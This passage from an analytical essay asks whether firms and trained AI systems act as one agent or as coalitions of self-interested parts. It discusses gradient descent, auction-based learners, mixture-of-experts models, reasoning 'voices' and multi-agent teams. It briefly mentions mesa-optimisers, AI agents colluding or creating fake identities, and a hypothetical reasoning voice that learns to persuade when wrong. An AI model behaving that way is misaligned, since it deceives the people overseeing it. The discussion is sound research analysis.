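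These findings count against the assumption that every part of a firm cares only about its own pay. They support Softmax's idea that members can adopt a group's goals as their own, but the group they care about may be a few friends in a field rather than their employer.

### When a firm behaves like one agent

Treating a firm as a single profit-seeking agent works best for decisions that headquarters can make and check itself. Large retailers and technology companies already plan on a very large scale. Uber, for example, forecasts demand to position its drivers, and data centres use similar methods to assign jobs to machines. Even a selfish chief executive has some reason to want the whole company to do well because, as Scharfstein and Stein note, an executive who wants a large empire will usually also want a valuable one.

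The prediction fails where employees know things that headquarters doesn't, and gain by using them. The pursuit of profit doesn't explain why the software company would give an extra discount to delay a sale, just as it doesn't explain the restaurant's free desserts. To predict the discount, we need to know the commission scheme and the salesperson's total for the quarter. The same applies to a factory's forecasts and the pace of a group of pickers. By Kulveit's test, such a firm is an agent that contains agents.

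The local conflicts were costly, but the firms kept operating. That is some evidence against the strongest form of the no-unity view, although a company that collapsed quickly would not have had seven years of sales records to study. These firms also had competitors, so they don't test Tivy's prediction about an agent without rivals.

Competition can remove badly organised firms, but it doesn't improve firms as reliably as natural selection improves bodies. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that companies vary and go bankrupt, but can't copy themselves. A division that becomes independent may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Bankruptcy also gives very little information about which of a company's many decisions caused it. A firm therefore can't inherit well-tested incentives the way an animal inherits its defences against cancer, so its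 managers have to keep finding and correcting the conflicts themselves.

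## Evidence from machine learning: whether trained systems have self-interested parts

Someone training a neural network can calculate how a change to each part would affect the result, and then change the part directly, whereas a manager can only guess what each employee contributes and how they will respond to a bonus. Finding parts with their own payoffs despite this much control would strongly support the no-unity view or the coalition view.

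### How gradient descent assigns credit

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its loss measures how far its outputs are from the ones its designers want. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly and all the others stayed fixed. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

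A network with only two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the input is 1, a is 2 and b is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 10, the error is 4, and the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 8. Raising a slightly raises the output three times as much, because b multiplies it, so the loss falls at a rate of 4 × 3 = 12 per unit of a. For b the rate is 4 × 2 = 8. If each weight increases by a hundredth of its rate, a becomes 2.12 and b becomes 3.08. The output rises to about 6.53 and the loss falls to about 6.02.

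Large networks have billions of weights. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, finding in one pass the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Each rate is like Wolpert and Tumer's difference payoff for a very small change, so every weight is adjusted to reduce the same total error, using a clear measure of its own effect.

Weights can still interfere with each other. Suppose they move by a fifth of their rates instead of a hundredth. Moving only a, to 4.4, would reduce the loss from 8 to 5.12, and moving only b, to 4.6, would reduce it to 0.32. Moving both makes the output overshoot to 20.24 and raises the loss to 52. The loss rises because the steps are too large to take at the same time, not because the weights have conflicting interests.

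### A network as a game

*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) showed that training can also be described as a game. In this game, each unit of the network after the inputs has a player, called a protagonist, who chooses the weights on the connections into that unit. All the protagonists have the same utility, the negative of the loss when the other players respond as well as they can.

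Those other players include an antagonist, whose utility is the opposite of the protagonists', and one "self-interested" helper per unit, called a zanni. A zanni picks a straight line to stand in for the function that its unit applies to its input. Its payoff is higher when the line gives a higher output, but the line may never rise above the true function. Its best choice is therefore the line that touches the function at the current input, which has the correct height and slope for backpropagation. So although the zannis have different payoffs from the protagonists, they do best by calculating these values accurately.

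Schuurmans and Zinkevich proved that for networks whose units apply smooth, convex functions, and whose weights can take any value, the game's equilibria correspond exactly to the points where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops. The loss can still be high at these points. If a and b are both 0 in the small network above, the output is 0 and the loss is 50. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0 and so doesn't reduce the loss, although setting them to 2 and 5 would solve the problem.

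The game also led to a new way to train networks. It uses regret matching, a method from game theory that moves each player towards the options that would have served it better so far. In tests on handwritten digits, networks trained this way made fewer errors on new images than networks trained with standard methods. Regret matching also set between 26% and 63% of the weights in each layer of one network to zero. It took 7% longer than a standard method on one type of network and 85% longer on another.

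The game is a useful description, but it doesn't give the units their own interests in the sense Tivy's argument requires. A protagonist can't gain while the network loses, so an experimenter would have no separate payoff to test for.

However, a shared loss doesn't rule out larger parts that have goals. The mesa-optimisers that worry Demski and Garrabrant would come from this kind of training, which can detect and remove conflicts only if they raise the loss.

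### Learners built as markets

Some researchers have built learning systems from parts with separate payoffs. In John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade algorithm, simple agents bid for the right to act on a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and can recover that payment from the agent that acts next.

Suppose a task takes three steps and pays 10 credits at the end. Agent B pays agent A 5 credits to take the second step, and agent C pays B 8 credits to take the last. B therefore makes 3 credits and C makes 2. An agent that leaves the problem in a useless state loses its bid, because no other agent will pay to take the next step. These payments pass credit for the final reward back along the chain to the agents that made it possible.

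Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist, added a way to introduce new agents and remove those that ran out of money. In 1999 Baum reported that it had learned to solve planning problems that involved rearranging stacks of blocks, when given some simple features and rewards for partial progress. But Chang, Kaushik and colleagues wrote in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that nobody had proved that bidding schemes like Holland's and Baum's would lead self-interested agents to the best result for the whole system.

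They supplied a proof for a different auction. The highest bidder acts, but pays only the second-highest bid:

winner's gain = reward + γ × highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid at this step

Here γ discounts later payments. A bidder can't lower the price it pays by bidding less, so it has no reason to understate what its turn is worth. However, the formula creates money. If the two highest bids at the next step are 50 and 3, the current winner receives 50 but the next winner pays 3. Agents may then learn to bring about situations that attract inflated bids, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

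An agent with a less valuable action can also keep control by bidding high. Suppose one agent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0 and gains 1. The second would have to bid more than 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

Giving every agent a copy with the same abilities remedies both problems. Each agent then has a rival that values every turn as it does, so the two highest bids should match and the payments should balance. It is then an equilibrium for every agent to bid the true value of its action to the whole system, and when they all do, the system behaves as well as possible.

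The experiments were small. In one, the system had to walk along a corridor of six positions to reach a reward. Without copies of its agents, it failed to learn the best policy, and in versions that let payments go out of balance, the agent for stepping away from the goal outbid the agent for stepping towards it. Another experiment used three ready-made skills: opening a door, walking to a green goal and walking to a blue one. When the researchers moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the market adapted much faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. Fewer of the market's weights had to change, which suggests that its parts were more independent. In a third experiment, the agents had to straighten and centre distorted images of digits so that a fixed program could recognise them, and they scored 0.933 out of 1 on average.

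These results support the aligned-incentives view, because agents with separate payoffs together produced something close to one sensible policy. But the proof shows only that honest bidding is an equilibrium, and learners may settle on a different one. The agents were also trained only to maximise credits, whereas a factory manager lobbying headquarters has other interests too. Finally, each bidder was a neural network that gradient descent had trained on a single payoff, so there was no market inside the bidders.

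Few researchers have worked on markets of this kind, and the large language models that now dominate the field learn by gradient descent on shared objectives. Researchers still use the idea in theory, for instance in the auction by Oesterheld and colleagues that Ngo adopted, and in proposals for coordinating separate AI systems. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, includes auctions and markets among the ways to align agents that may have different owners, but warns that such agents could collude or create fake identities.

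### Experts that share one objective

Many language models have parts that specialise and seem to compete. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token (a word or piece of a word). The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs together in proportion to the scores. If it runs two experts with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, it weights their outputs 75% and 25%.

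Developers of leading models evidently think mixture-of-experts designs are worthwhile. In the exchange with Ngo, Wyeth mistakenly said that they don't seem to be, and gave this as one reason for thinking that successful machine learning doesn't look like a coalition. According to DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them (about 5.5%) for each token. Moonshot AI's documentation for Kimi K2.5, from 2026, lists about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token, with a router choosing eight of 384 experts. The design lets a model store far more than it has to compute with at any moment, though the whole model still has to fit in memory.

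The success of mixture-of-experts models gives little support to the coalition view. Designers train the experts and the router together to reduce the model's loss, and no expert is rewarded for being chosen. An expert that is useful early on gets more tokens, learns more from them and becomes more useful still, while others go unused. Designers counter this by penalising uneven use or, as DeepSeek did, by adjusting the router's choices in favour of underused experts. Experts with a stake in being chosen might resist these corrections, but gradient descent changes an expert only in ways that should reduce the whole model's loss.

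Hyland and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models as a sign that multi-agent systems can be efficient. They mainly have in mind systems whose agents differ in objectives, permissions, abilities or knowledge. The experts in these models differ in ability, which is enough for efficiency, but they would also need different objectives to have conflicting interests.

### Voices in a chain of reasoning

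Better evidence for Minsky's society of mind might come from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that this working often reads like an argument among several people. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for conversational behaviour in the text.

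After the researchers adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to pose questions and then answer them, and about 21 points more likely to shift perspective. In R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five distinct voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

To check that Gemini could tell voices apart, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. This is reasonable evidence that Gemini can separate different people, but weaker evidence about a text that may have had only one author, because Gemini could presumably also separate the characters in a novelist's dialogue.

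The researchers also tested whether the conversational style helps. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they chose a pattern of activity that is linked to conversation and appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% over 1,024 problems. When they pushed the pattern the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

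The model also checked its results more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern, so a simpler explanation is that a word of surprise prompts it to look again. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped much less, raising accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. In the statistical analysis, the checking and planning habits that the researchers measured accounted for less than half of the main effect, so extra checking may not fully explain it.

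In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer, 10% for the right format and none for conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps, and the model began to question itself and to set approaches against each other. By step 120, Gemini found two personas, one working methodically and the other trying things out. Copies of the model first trained on written dialogues learned faster than copies first trained on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy by step 40 compared with 28%. But the copy without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

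These voices are not rewarded separately. The whole chain of reasoning receives a reward of 1 if it ends in the right answer, correctly formatted, and 0.1 if it ends in a wrong answer, so the voice that made a mistake gets the same reward as the one that caught it. The voices resemble a barrister who rehearses the other side's case in order to win for one client.

A designer could give the voices separate incentives, for example by rewarding one voice whenever the model adopted its suggestion. That voice might then learn to be persuasive even when it was wrong, which would give the model the kind of conflict Tivy describes. Kim and colleagues don't claim that the voices are agents in this sense. They decline to say whether the text records a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion.

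### When several agents beat one

Developers also build teams from separate copies of a language model, each with its own instructions and record of what it has done. The strong version of the coalition view might predict that teams do better on hard problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked alone and an aggregator joined their results. In the second they debated, in the third a coordinator directed them, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and design, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the designs had the same tools and instructions, and similar limits on computing.

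The results varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks tested, using a team had an average effect of −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks required short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe research, inventory check and crafting among three agents, and used much of its budget on messages.

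Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. The best team beat a single agent at office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and teams with a coordinator did 19% worse than a single agent on a set of command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded 34% of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold explained only about 37% of the variation in results in cases held back for testing. The threshold may also move as AI models improve.

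*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens that teams of agents processed while building web applications. It found that the number per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as agents were added. For example, if one agent working alone used 100,000 tokens and eight agents used 40,000 each, the team would use 320,000 in total, more than three times as many. A low token count also doesn't show that the application works.

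These teams failed even though every agent was trying to complete the same task. Each agent had seen only part of the work and had to condense what it knew into messages. Two data centres with the same goal but different information could fail in the same way. The study doesn't show how the same teams would behave if each agent received a different reward.

Hyland and colleagues want to keep the parts separate, even though they accept that this gives less general ability for the same computing power. They would limit each agent in a company's system so that none could do all three of the following: read private data, take in untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone. They also warn that a coordinator with unlimited access would recreate a single powerful agent at a higher level. Wyeth expects optimisation to work against this separation by turning parts into components. If he is right,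 somebody will have to maintain the limits against pressure to remove them.

### Whether larger models have more coherent goals

Researchers have also studied whether language models behave as though they had one consistent set of goals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to fit a utility function to their answers. The fit was better for more capable models, which were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, so avoiding cycles takes some consistency.

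Critics doubt that stated preferences tell us much. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested surveys of models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), and found that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were presented. Such answers can still look consistent when averaged. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If researchers ask each question in both orders and average the answers, the model will appear indifferent between all the options, which is consistent. Averaging can reveal a real preference in noisy answers, but it can also hide how easily the wording changes a particular choice.

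Even stable answers wouldn't prove that a model has no competing parts. Harsanyi's theorem describes a group whose members all want different things but whose choices fit a single utility function. Mazeika's result counts against bargaining that keeps changing the outcome, but it can't distinguish a model with one goal from a model whose competing parts have agreed on a fixed compromise.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, seems to point the other way. They divided models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call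 a model more incoherent when variance makes up a larger share of its error.

They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Making models larger didn't reliably reduce this incoherence, and in several settings it increased it. This is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can give consistent answers to short questions about its preferences and still act incoherently in a long task.

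### Inconsistency and conflict

Variance in a model's answers is not enough to distinguish competing subagents from random error in a single process. The model that alternates between 7 and 13 might contain one part that favours 7 and another that favours 13, taking turns in control. It might also be a single process that sometimes goes wrong by chance, because language models usually choose each token partly at random, and one unlucky choice early in a long chain of working can change everything after it.

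A model whose parts conflict can also give consistent answers. If the two parts had agreed on the midpoint, the model would output 10 every time. It would still be a coalition, but its answers would have no variance and, in this case, no error.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing what a suspected part stands to gain, as with the waiter's tips. If a part is pursuing the answer 13, it should push harder for 13 when it has more to gain, and find another route when the experimenter blocks the usual one. Random error would do neither. The experimenter would also have to show that the part keeps pushing when this makes the whole model do worse. The variance that Hägele and colleagues measured and the voices that Gemini counted in DeepSeek-R1's working can't meet that standard, because neither study gave a part something to gain from an outcome that was worse for the model.
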